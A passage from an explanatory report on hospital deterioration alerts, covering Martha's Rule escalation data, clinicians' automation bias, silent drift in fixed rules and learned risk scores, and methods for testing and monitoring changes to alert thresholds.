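| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer or specialist referral and 1,930 to another change in treatment. Many of the other calls also revealed a problem, such as a delayed investigation or a medication error. The route is rarely used. There were 1,180 calls in March 2026, in a country with about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, so the route adds little work compared with almost any alert.

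From June 2025, hospitals also recorded whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered escalation anyway. It would not have done so for 1,816 (81%) of the 2,255 deterioration calls with an earlier score. Of those 1,816, 254 led to a transfer or specialist referral and 994 to another change in treatment.

Concerns raised under Martha's Rule help identify over a hundred patients a month who need a change in care and whom the early warning score had not flagged. But the data do not show that scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients, because patients whom the score caught are underrepresented. People use Martha's Rule when they think staff are not responding, and staff are more likely to be responding already if the score has triggered. NHS England warns against using the data to compare methods of escalation.

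The remaining 439 calls were for patients whose score would have triggered escalation anyway. Some calls may have come before the team had time to arrive. In others, the alert had probably worked but the response had not, and neither a lower threshold nor a better score would have helped.

Some patients have no one who will call a Martha's Rule helpline for them. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes an evaluation at three hospitals that found barriers for several groups, including isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and people who have difficulty with the language. In a survey of 2,047 people, 32% had heard of the rule, and those with higher education were four times as likely to know of it. If a hospital cancels an alert because it assumes a relative will speak up, patients without a relative to do so will bear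 most of the risk.

### Staff who defer to a wrong score

All these forms of override depend on clinicians trusting their own judgment when it conflicts with the computer's. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, suggest that they often don't.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explaining them did not prevent the drop, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in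 the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023).

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The results show how far a few correct suggestions can lead experts to accept a wrong one, but they do not predict how often a real system would mislead its users, because the errors were planted.

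A smaller effect appeared in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 experiment in which people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. Giving an answer first may have made people more willing to stand by it, although the two experiments differ in many other ways. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and that they train with intentionally wrong advice.

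Warnings may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors, then continued without it. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to adopt its errors. But hospital conditions differ from those in a laboratory, and staff who see a warning every day may start to ignore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when advice is hard to check, as a learned score is at the bedside when it comes without reasons.

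Most of these experiments tested diagnostic suggestions, but a deterioration score can also mislead by staying low. Interviews suggest this happens even with fixed rules. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, several nurses described colleagues who suspected a patient was deteriorating but did not act because the score had not reached its threshold. A clinical nurse consultant described having to remind staff that they could call the emergency team anyway.

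### When an override protects the patient

Clinician override is a better safeguard against false alerts than against missed ones. A nurse who responds to a wrongly high score can see that the patient is well and cancel the alert, but a wrongly low score gives nobody a reason to check. Staff who become concerned for other reasons then have to escalate despite the low score, which is easier if they have clear authority and legal protection.

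A hospital can estimate how often staff would still notice patients in time if a score suppressed their alerts. In the earlier worked example, suppression hides three true alerts per 10,000 patient-days and about 82 false alerts for each true one. If staff would notice one of those three patients in time without an alert, suppression causes only two misses, and the ratio improves to about 124 false alerts suppressed per miss.

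However, the hospital can't estimate this from wards where staff have never seen the score. A low score on the screen might make staff less likely to notice that patient. It might also discourage them from escalating patients who never triggered the rule, and those patients would not appear in any count of suppressed alerts. If the score led staff to overlook two such patients per 10,000 patient-days, there would be four misses instead of two, and the ratio would fall to about 62. A hospital that accepts 86 false alerts per detected event should then keep the rule's alerts.

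## How an alert's sensitivity changes without a decision

Calculations like these hold only while the rule and the score work as they did when the hospital measured them. An alert can lose sensitivity for years without anyone changing its threshold, because a drug code changes, the mix of patients shifts, or the alert itself changes what happens to patients. This can happen to both fixed rules and learned scores.

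### Rules that stop firing

Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, often disturbs the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a fixed rule that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, so it kept looking for code 40. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that one of them found the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the alert.

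The alert had become less frequent only gradually because patients already taking the drug kept the old code, which still triggered it, and new patients would not have triggered it in their first year anyway. The researchers estimate that 9,774 of an expected 33,293 alerts (29%) never fired, though some of these would have been repeats for the same patient.

The researchers then graphed the hospital's other alerts and found that one for lead screening in two-year-olds had failed for 850 days, with about 177,000 missed alerts. Somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition had a value to match, so no child could meet them. The manual change log had no entry for the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

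Faults that produced too many alerts came to light much faster. After a software upgrade, the same system produced 1.24 million alerts when about 381,000 were expected, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram. Many users complained immediately. When an alert fails to appear, users see nothing to complain about, so a hospital that relies on complaints will mostly find the faults that produce too many alerts. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers. Of these, 27 had experienced malfunctions, and user reports were by far the most common way of finding them. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar faults across organisations and record systems.

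A rule can also work as configured and still miss dangerous cases. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an organisation whose system warned about duplicate drugs unless the patient took them by different routes. That exception makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and the same drug in tablets, but it hid the warning for patients receiving one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection.

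A national rule can work differently from one laboratory to the next. Since 2015, NHS England has required laboratories to use the same algorithm to detect acute kidney injury. Aylward, Casula and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency of alerts*, ran their own version of it on 9.1 million creatinine results from 29 laboratories and compared the output with the alerts those laboratories had sent to a national registry. Agreement was 0.98 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but between 0.17 and 0.23 at three laboratories.

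The 0.98 is less reassuring than it looks, because neither the laboratory nor the researchers' version produced an alert for 80% of the results. The published counts imply that about 16% of the alerts from the researchers' version had no matching laboratory alert. For the most severe injury, the share was 20%. Some of the missing laboratory alerts may have fired without reaching the registry.

### Different patients, same threshold

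Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using a threshold of 6 throughout. The share of inpatients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported that there were too many.

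Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the 3,525 absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The other alerts must have come from new patients who were sicker than those they replaced, or who had an illness that raised the score. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether sensitivity rose or fell.

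The sensitivity of a fixed rule also depends on which illnesses patients have. In the Norwegian study of transfers to intensive care, only 24% of patients with heart attacks or unstable angina, internal bleeding, or kidney and electrolyte disease had reached a NEWS2 of 5, compared with 71% of everyone else. If those three groups rose from 19% to 39% of transfers, perhaps because the hospital opened a heart unit, overall sensitivity would fall from 62% to about 53%.

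### New tests, missing results and software updates

If a laboratory adopts a potassium method that reads 0.1 lower than the old one, its alert limit of 6.0 is equivalent to 6.1 under the old method. Learned scores have many more inputs that can change in this way. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new batches of reagents, new analysers, and changes in coding and sampling among the causes.

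Hospitals may find it hard to predict which changes will affect a model. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues studied a model that predicted deaths at seven Toronto hospitals (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, 2025). Two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the researchers detected no shift in the data. But they detected shifts at a hospital where the number of tests for BNP and for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, had changed. The model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A change in which tests doctors order can therefore harm a model's performance more than a change in how the laboratory runs them. A model like the one in Wigan, which assumes that a missing BNP is normal, would be especially vulnerable if doctors began ordering the test less often.

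A change in charting habits could have a similar effect. If a hospital introduced a new schedule for routine nursing checks, CONCERN scores could change on every ward even if the patients stayed the same.

A vendor's update can change what a threshold means. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first Epic Sepsis Model was a regression with fixed weights, while the second version, released in November 2022, uses boosted trees and is trained locally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, at one hospital using the second version, the highest score during a stay was 3 or less for half of stays and 13 or more for about a quarter. If the hospital had kept the old threshold of 6, between a quarter and a half of stays would have triggered an alert. It chose 25, which gave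 a sensitivity of 62%. Other hospitals cannot assume the same sensitivity, since *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version across four health systems.

An update can also improve a model overall while making it much worse for some patients. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used 78,475 visits to simulate two updates to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. One update retrained the model on its original inputs. The other added any laboratory results available three hours after arrival. Each model flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores.

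| | Original inputs | Laboratory results added |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| Flagged, of all admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Flagged, of admitted patients with laboratory results | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Flagged, of admitted patients without them | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The larger model had learned, correctly, that patients without test results are usually at lower risk, and its risk estimates for them became more accurate. But it was no better at distinguishing which of them were sick, so sick patients without results dropped below tested patients in the ranking. At a second hospital, the share of admitted patients without results whom the model flagged fell from 22.6% to 4.9%, and among Black patients it fell from 14.9% to 1.6%.

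Siddappa and colleagues largely solved the problem by setting a separate threshold for patients without results. The model then flagged 18.7% of admitted patients without results and 38.1% of all admitted patients. Admission is a much milder outcome than deterioration, but the same thing happened to a lesser extent when the model predicted intensive care or death.

### When successful treatment looks like a false alarm

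Updating the model can also turn off an alert that works. Suppose a group of patients has an 8% risk of deteriorating, early treatment halves that risk, and the hospital sets the alert to fire at 5%. The first model is trained on records from before the alert existed, so it estimates 8% and the alert fires. Staff treat the patients, and only 4% deteriorate. A second model trained on these newer records estimates 4%, so the alert stops and the risk returns to 8%. The second model correctly predicted the risk when staff get an alert, but the hospital needed to know the risk without one to decide whether to keep it.

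Training on all past records slows this process. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites research in which this approach was more robust to feedback than updating on recent data alone. If every period in the example has the same number of patients, successive models would estimate 8%, 6%, 5.3%, 5.0% and 4.8%. The alert would last for four versions instead of one, but would still be lost with the fifth.

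Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, notes that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the model has little influence on its own future data. The paper extends the analysis to strong influence by assuming that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. A stable model may still be unsafe, because its risk estimates could be correct only for patients who receive treatment.

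Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this feedback with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one of them to predict death after admission to intensive care. In the next period, they changed the outcome from death to survival for some of the patients the model had correctly flagged, as if the alert had saved them. They then retrained the model and repeated the process.

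When only 5% of correct predictions led to a rescue, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one round of retraining. The researchers reset the threshold each time to keep sensitivity at 90%, so specificity fell from 44% to 27% and false alarms increased. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, so a hospital that kept its old threshold would probably have lost sensitivity.

That effect is surprisingly large for so few rescues, which may not explain all of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients correctly predicted to survive would instead die because a low score led staff to neglect them. If 10% of patients in intensive care die, this would change about as many outcomes as the rescues do. These deaths directly reduce the AUC because they occur among patients with low scores. The researchers also tested the models on the altered records, in which every rescued patient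 counts as a false alarm, so part of the decline reflects how they measured performance.

The simulation still shows why better record-keeping matters. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model data on which patients had been treated because of a prediction, and tried excluding those patients. Neither method fully restored performance, and both require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends keeping such records.

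An alert can also distort a model built for another purpose. In a second experiment, researchers used one model to warn of kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. The training records included 404 deaths linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings succeeded, 185 of those outcomes changed, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

Fixed rules can distort the data in the same way. Laboratories have telephoned wards about high potassium for decades, and doctors treat it, so the records probably contain few cardiac arrests among these patients. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that were altered or hidden by earlier decisions about whom to examine and treat. A model trained on such records could learn that a potassium of 6.4 is fairly safe, although it may be safe only because the laboratory's call leads to treatment.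 If the hospital then lets a low score cancel the call, it removes the treatment that made the score low. This is a strong reason not to suppress a critical alert on the evidence of past records alone.

Feedback can push scores up as well. The Epic deterioration index predicts rapid response calls, among other events, and these calls became more common in New Jersey after the alerts began. If the model were retrained on those records, calls prompted by its own alerts would count as correct predictions.

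### Retraining on overrides

Retraining a model on overrides can teach it to treat necessary alerts as unnecessary. Hospitals may still want to do it, because staff respond to an alert within minutes while outcomes can take days to appear. In the audit of outpatient prescribing, prescribers overrode 78% of kidney-function alerts, and reviewers agreed with only 12% of those overrides. Training on those responses would label 78 of every 100 alerts unnecessary, and about 69 of those labels would be wrong by the reviewers' judgment.

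Retraining would also make the mistake hard to correct. Once a filter hides a type of alert, nobody can accept or override those alerts, so later records contain no responses that could show the filter was wrong. The filter could learn from temporary conditions too. If staff dismissed more alerts during an understaffed winter, a model retrained in spring might hide those alerts even after staffing had recovered.

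### How a fall from 70% to 63% stays hidden

All of these causes can lower the scores of deteriorating patients, and even a small drop matters. Suppose those scores follow a normal distribution and the alert has a sensitivity of 70%. The threshold is then 0.524 standard deviations below the average score of deteriorating patients. If their scores fall by 0.2 standard deviations and the threshold stays where it is,

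sensitivity = Φ(0.524 − 0.2) = Φ(0.324) ≈ 63%,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies above a point *z* standard deviations below its average.

For the hospital in the earlier worked example, with 100 deteriorations in 10,000 patient-days, the figures would be as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations caught | 70 | 63 |
| Deteriorations missed | 30 | 37 |
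| False alerts | 495 | 495 |
| All alerts | 565 | 558 |
| Patient-days classified correctly | 94.8% | 94.7% |

The score misses almost a quarter more deteriorations, but the number of alerts falls by only 1%, and overall accuracy hardly changes because nearly all patient-days are uneventful. If other patients' scores rose by even a hundredth of a standard deviation, the extra false alerts would outnumber the lost correct ones. Counting missed deteriorations is better but slow, because with 100 deteriorations, chance alone can change the number caught by about nine in either direction.

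A stable AUC doesn't rule out the problem either, because the AUC stays the same if every patient's score falls by the same amount. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems in use, including a ward deterioration score, identifies this as a recurrent failure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* gives a related example from an emergency department, where a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an AUC of 0.860 on its training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. Yet its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is a flattering baseline, since models usually fit their own training data well, but a hospital that watched only the AUC would have seen no problem.

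Average sensitivity can also hide a much larger loss in one group. If the drift affects only a fifth of deteriorating patients, a fall in overall sensitivity from 70% to 63% means that sensitivity in that group has halved, from 70% to 35%.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for uneven drift of this kind in 1.74 million operations on American veterans between 2013 and 2023. Their model for predicting pneumonia after surgery lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients. They then updated the model whenever its predicted risks no longer matched outcomes in the whole population. This improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap between them.

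Updating a readmission model restored its overall accuracy but pushed its sensitivity below the starting level, probably because readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%. Correcting the model for this drop would lower its risk estimates, so fewer patients would reach the same threshold. Updating a model can therefore reduce an alert's sensitivity, as can leaving it out of date.

Many hospitals would struggle to notice a change in an alert's sensitivity. Most institutions in the interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* checked their models only ad hoc. One informatics specialist recalled starting with a yearly check because until then "we weren't monitoring anything".

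### How a score passes its drift to a fixed rule

When a learned score controls a fixed rule, these problems affect the rule too. A hospital could keep its potassium limit at 6.0 and its NEWS2 trigger at 5 for years, and the alerts that reach staff would still change as the score drifted. The table shows how many of the 100 deteriorations each arrangement in the worked example would catch, again assuming independent errors. In the last column, the score has stopped working and the computer treats it as zero for every patient.

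| Arrangement | At first | After a drift of 0.2 standard deviations | Score reads zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Either fires | 88 | 85 | 60 |
| Both must agree | 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Suppression | 57 | 56 | 0 |

If the score can cancel the existing rule's alerts, a failure can remove all of them. The hospital avoids this risk if it uses the score only to add alerts, because the rule's alerts then continue however badly the score fails.

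After drift, suppression hides between four and five correct alerts instead of three, so the number of false alerts it removes for each correct alert it hides drops from about 82 to 56. A hospital that approved suppression because it would accept one miss to avoid 70 false alerts should now switch it off.

Drift affects a shifted limit in a similar way. At a threshold probability of 2%, an alert fires for a Birmingham patient with a NEWS2 of 5 or 6 only if the learned score gives a likelihood ratio of at least 1.7. If a change in the data lowers the patient's ratio from 2.2 to 1.4, the alert no longer fires, even though the patient is just as ill and their NEWS2 still warrants an urgent assessment.

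A hospital can guard against the complete failure in the last column by keeping the rule's alert whenever the score is missing or out of date. This does not protect against slow drift, because a drifting score still arrives on time and looks normal.

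## Testing and monitoring a threshold change

Slow drift gives no outward sign, so a hospital that lets a score change an alert threshold has to test the change beforehand and keep testing it afterwards. A careful hospital would first apply the new threshold to past records, then run it silently on current patients, and then try it on a few wards with a preset limit on lost sensitivity. After general rollout, it would monitor the threshold and restore the old one if results passed a limit agreed in advance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models. The best examples of these steps come from different hospitals and different kinds of alert.

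### Replaying past records

A replay applies the old and new limits to the same records and compares the results. Goel, Poole and colleagues (2016) did this in *Safety Analysis of Proposed Data-Driven Physiologic Alarm Parameters for Hospitalized Children*. At the Stanford children's hospital they studied, the old limits for heart rate and breathing rate classed about half of all measurements as abnormal. They used the records of 7,202 children to set new limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles for each of 14 age groups. Hospital committees had rejected wider limits because many of the 99th percentile values would already worry a clinician.

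In a separate group of 2,287 children, the new limits reduced the number of measurements classed as abnormal by 56%, from 43,285 to 19,240. The researchers also checked 148 rapid response calls and cardiac arrests. In the 12 hours before these events, 144 patients had a measurement outside the old limits and 138 had one outside the new limits. The new limits missed eight patients whom the old ones caught, and caught two whom the old ones missed. Staff had called for help with those eight because of other problems, such as low oxygen or vomiting blood. Goel and colleagues concluded that the new limits were at least as safe.

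That conclusion is too strong. Losing eight of 144 patients is a 6% loss, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 11%. The record review shows why staff called the team, but an earlier alarm for fast breathing may already have brought a nurse to the bedside. The old limits' 97% is also a poor benchmark because, when half of all measurements are abnormal, almost any child measured several times in 12 hours will have at least one abnormal measurement.

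The replay used values that nurses had charted, not the monitors' own readings. An editorial on the study, *pushing limits*, notes that charted values can't predict the number of monitor alarms and advises hospitals to test new limits on their own monitor data first. In a later paper, *Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation*, limits based on hospital data reduced alarms on a paediatric unit by only 21%, which fits this warning.

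To replay a learned score, the hospital has to recalculate it as often as the live system will, with the same pauses between alerts. Each calculation should use only results that were in the record at that time, since a potassium sample taken at nine may not have a result until ten. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* describes a replay over 60,251 patient-days in children's intensive care, with 504 critical deteriorations. The researchers plotted alerts per patient-day against the share of deteriorations caught at every threshold, with scores calculated every one, two or 12 hours and with different pauses between alerts. A hospital can use such a graph to see how many extra alerts each setting would produce.

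### Silent running

Because researchers have cleaned the old data, a replay can miss faults that silent running reveals. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on past images to 0.50 in silent running, which is no better than chance. At the preset threshold the model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and checking sensitivity alone would have missed the failure.

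The new patients were younger than those in the training data, but adjusting for age hardly helped. The main problem was that the model had been trained on images in one file format and was now receiving another. Converting the files raised the AUC to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model and ran it silently again on 711 kidneys, where it had an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

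Before a hospital suppresses any alerts, it can also use silent running to measure much of what would be lost. The computer marks the alerts that it would have hidden, but staff still receive them and examine the patients.

Running the old and new thresholds on the same patients also gives a more precise comparison. Suppose that, out of 100 deteriorations, the new threshold misses 10 that the old one catches and catches none that the old one misses. The 95% interval for the lost sensitivity is about 5 to 18 percentage points. If the hospital instead compared 100 deteriorations under the old threshold with a different 100 under the new one, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so it could not be sure that sensitivity had fallen.

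The old system can also keep running silently after the change. Four American health systems did this when they replaced the first Epic Sepsis Model with the second, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The old model's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new model ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so each system needed its own.

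Hospitals have no accepted standard for how long to run a score silently. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review led by the university that found wide variation and a lack of clear guidelines. Over six months and 1,052 admissions, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently tested a model that predicts children's length of stay (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). Every admission has a length of stay to compare with the prediction, but only a few patients deteriorate. A hospital testing a deterioration score should therefore continue until a set number of patients have deteriorated, rather than stop after a set number of months.

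### Why missed patients disappear from the data

Even a long period of silent running does not solve the problem of selective labels, because earlier alerts and treatment affect which outcomes appear in the records. Suppose the fixed rule in the earlier worked example catches 60 of 100 deteriorations, and treatment then prevents half of those 60. The records will show 30 deteriorations after an alert and 40 without one, so the rule's sensitivity will appear to be 43% instead of 60%. The 30 patients whose deterioration was prevented will look like false alarms, and if a score would have hidden their alerts, the hospital would wrongly count that as 30 false alarms avoided.

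Once the hospital suppresses an alert, staff are no longer prompted to examine the patient, so a milder deterioration may go unrecorded. If the hospital counts rapid response calls as events, suppression can lower the event count simply by reducing calls.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated how far missing outcomes can distort a model's measured performance. The model's true AUC was 0.84. The measured AUC was 0.68 when outcomes were more often available for patients who were hard to predict, and 0.91 when they were more often available for patients who were easy to predict.

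They then used Stanford records to simulate an alert advising doctors not to order blood tests whose results a model could predict. If doctors followed the advice, the tests that the model was surest about would disappear from the data and the difficult ones would remain. The measured AUC fell by up to 20% even though the model was just as good as before, so a hospital might have scrapped it unnecessarily.

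Hospitals are also hard to compare because their clinicians order tests differently. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive care records in which a raised troponin, for example, appears only if a clinician ordered the test.

### Finding the missed patients

| Remedy | Patients whom nobody examined | Patients whom treatment rescued | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a random sample of suppressed alerts | Finds misses that left a trace in the record | Relies on reviewers' judgment | Depends on what staff wrote down |
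| Restore a random share of suppressed alerts | Staff examine them | Does not help | Slow |
| Withhold a random share of alerts near the threshold | Does not help | Shows what happens without the alert | Some patients lose an alert |
| Count outcomes that treatment alters less | Does not help | Still counts them | Usually needs a test |

Reviewing a sample of suppressed alerts is the easiest remedy to start with. If reviewers find no misses among *n* suppressed alerts, the highest miss rate *m* that is still plausible with 95% confidence satisfies

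(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05.

If reviewers find no misses among 300 suppressed alerts, *m* is about 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many false alerts the hospital would accept to catch one more deterioration. A NEWS2 trigger of 5 in Birmingham implies 86. At that ratio, at most one suppressed alert in 87, or 1.15%, may be a miss, so a sample of 300 is just large enough. But if reviewers recognise only two-thirds of the misses, the true rate could be 1.5%, which is too high.

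Requiring a sample with no misses would also reject many safe filters. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing no misses in 300 suppressed alerts. To pass such a filter about 80% of the time, the hospital would have to review about 1,300 suppressed alerts and allow up to eight misses.

Reviewers have to judge what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies this idea to patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone can observe a recovery. It argues that statistical corrections are hard to justify when those decisions depend on things staff saw at the bedside but did not record. Expert judgment can also be wrong, so two reviewers should judge each case separately, without seeing the score.

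Randomisation depends less on judgment. Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small random share of alerts and giving those patients more weight in the analysis. In one simulation, withholding 5% of alerts and counting each patient whose alert was withheld as 20 patients recovered the true AUC. The estimate became less precise as the withheld share shrank.

A hospital that suppresses alerts can send a random tenth of the hidden alerts anyway and count each one as ten. Staff then examine those patients, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on a reviewer reading the notes. In the worked example, suppression hides about 226 alerts a month at a 300-bed hospital. Sending a tenth of them would take 13 months to reach 300 alerts, while collecting 300 for review would take about six weeks. The hospital can speed this up by sending a larger share of the alerts just below the score's cut-off,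 where misses are probably most common, as long as it records each alert's chance of being sent.

Finally, the hospital can choose outcomes that treatment is less likely to change. Prompt treatment may prevent a cardiac arrest, but it does not change the potassium level in a sample taken beforehand. Similarly, a patient treated successfully for a heart attack still has a raised troponin. Using these outcomes keeps the hospital from counting an alert as false because treatment worked. Patients whom nobody tested have no such results, so the hospital still needs one of the other methods.

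### The ethics of withholding an alert

Randomly withholding alerts is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the warning helps. That may be true of a repeat NEWS2 alert at a score of 5, but it isn't true of a first potassium result of 6.4, because the danger is serious and doctors can treat it quickly. Limiting randomization to patients near the threshold also reduces the risk, since the sickest patients keep their alerts.

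Avoiding randomisation also has drawbacks, because a hospital that suppresses an alert for everyone exposes more patients to the change and learns less from it. But this does not justify randomising at a hospital that could have left the alert unchanged.

Staff may feel reassured when no alert appears, so the hospital should tell them that some alerts are missing and that they can always escalate. It also needs a plan for stopping the test early, because an ethics board can misjudge the risks, as the University of Pennsylvania's did with the block on drug orders.

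Restoring alerts raises fewer ethical problems than withholding them. Once a hospital has decided to suppress certain alerts, restoring some at random gives the affected patients a safeguard they would otherwise lose.

### A limited trial

Before trying the new threshold on wards, the hospital should state how much sensitivity it is willing to lose. In the worked example, suppression removes 248 false alerts per 10,000 patient-days. If catching one deterioration is worth 86 false alerts, the hospital can lose at most 2.9 of the 100 deteriorations (248 ÷ 86), which would lower the rule's sensitivity from 60% to about 57%. The upper end of the uncertainty interval for the loss, not only the best estimate, should be within this limit.

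Checking that suppression doesn't hide too many correct alerts requires a lot of data. The limit is 4.8% of the rule's 60 correct alerts. If suppression actually hides 2%, the hospital needs about 280 correct alerts for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below the limit. A 300-bed hospital would take about five months to collect these, ideally during silent running, while staff still receive every alert.

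A trial on three 20-bed wards would include only about 11 correct alerts from the rule each month, too few to measure a small loss. It can still reveal practical faults, large harms and changes in behaviour, such as nurses checking patients less often once the alerts stop.

No hospital seems to have published a trial that suppressed a fixed trigger and set in advance how much sensitivity could be lost. The paediatric unit that reduced its alarms by 21% is a partial example. Staff checked each emergency against the old and new limits and found that every patient whose heart or breathing rate was outside the old limits was also outside the new ones.

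Missing a preset target also has to lead to action. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that wanted a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of about 7.2%. An earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged, so the researchers chose a threshold meant to avoid fatigue. The threshold met the false positive target, but sensitivity was only 76%. That may have been a sensible compromise, but a hospital that treats its sensitivity target as a safety limit would have to lower the threshold or stop using it.

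### How long it takes to detect a loss

After the launch, the hospital can compare sensitivity in two periods. To detect a fall from 70% to 60% with 80% power, using the usual 5% significance level, the number of deteriorations it needs in each period is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 356.

The table gives the time required at a hospital with 300 occupied beds and one deterioration per 100 patient-days.

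| Fall in sensitivity | Deteriorations needed in each period | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 60%, all patients | 356 | 4 months |
| 70% to 63%, all patients | 713 | 8 months |
| 70% to 35%, in a group with a fifth of deteriorations | 31 in that group | 7 weeks |

At Birmingham's lower event rate, detecting the fall from 70% to 60% would take about 17 months in each period.

The last two rows describe the same fault if drift affects only that one group. A subgroup check would find it much sooner, because the loss is much larger within the group. But a hospital that checks 20 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm each time, so it should choose the groups in advance and recheck any that look worse.

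A threshold can also look safer than it is when tested on a small group. Kwong and colleagues found a sensitivity above 90% in every group they could assess, including 100% in girls. But the girls had only six obstructed kidneys in total, so the true sensitivity for them could have been as low as about 54%.

### Control charts

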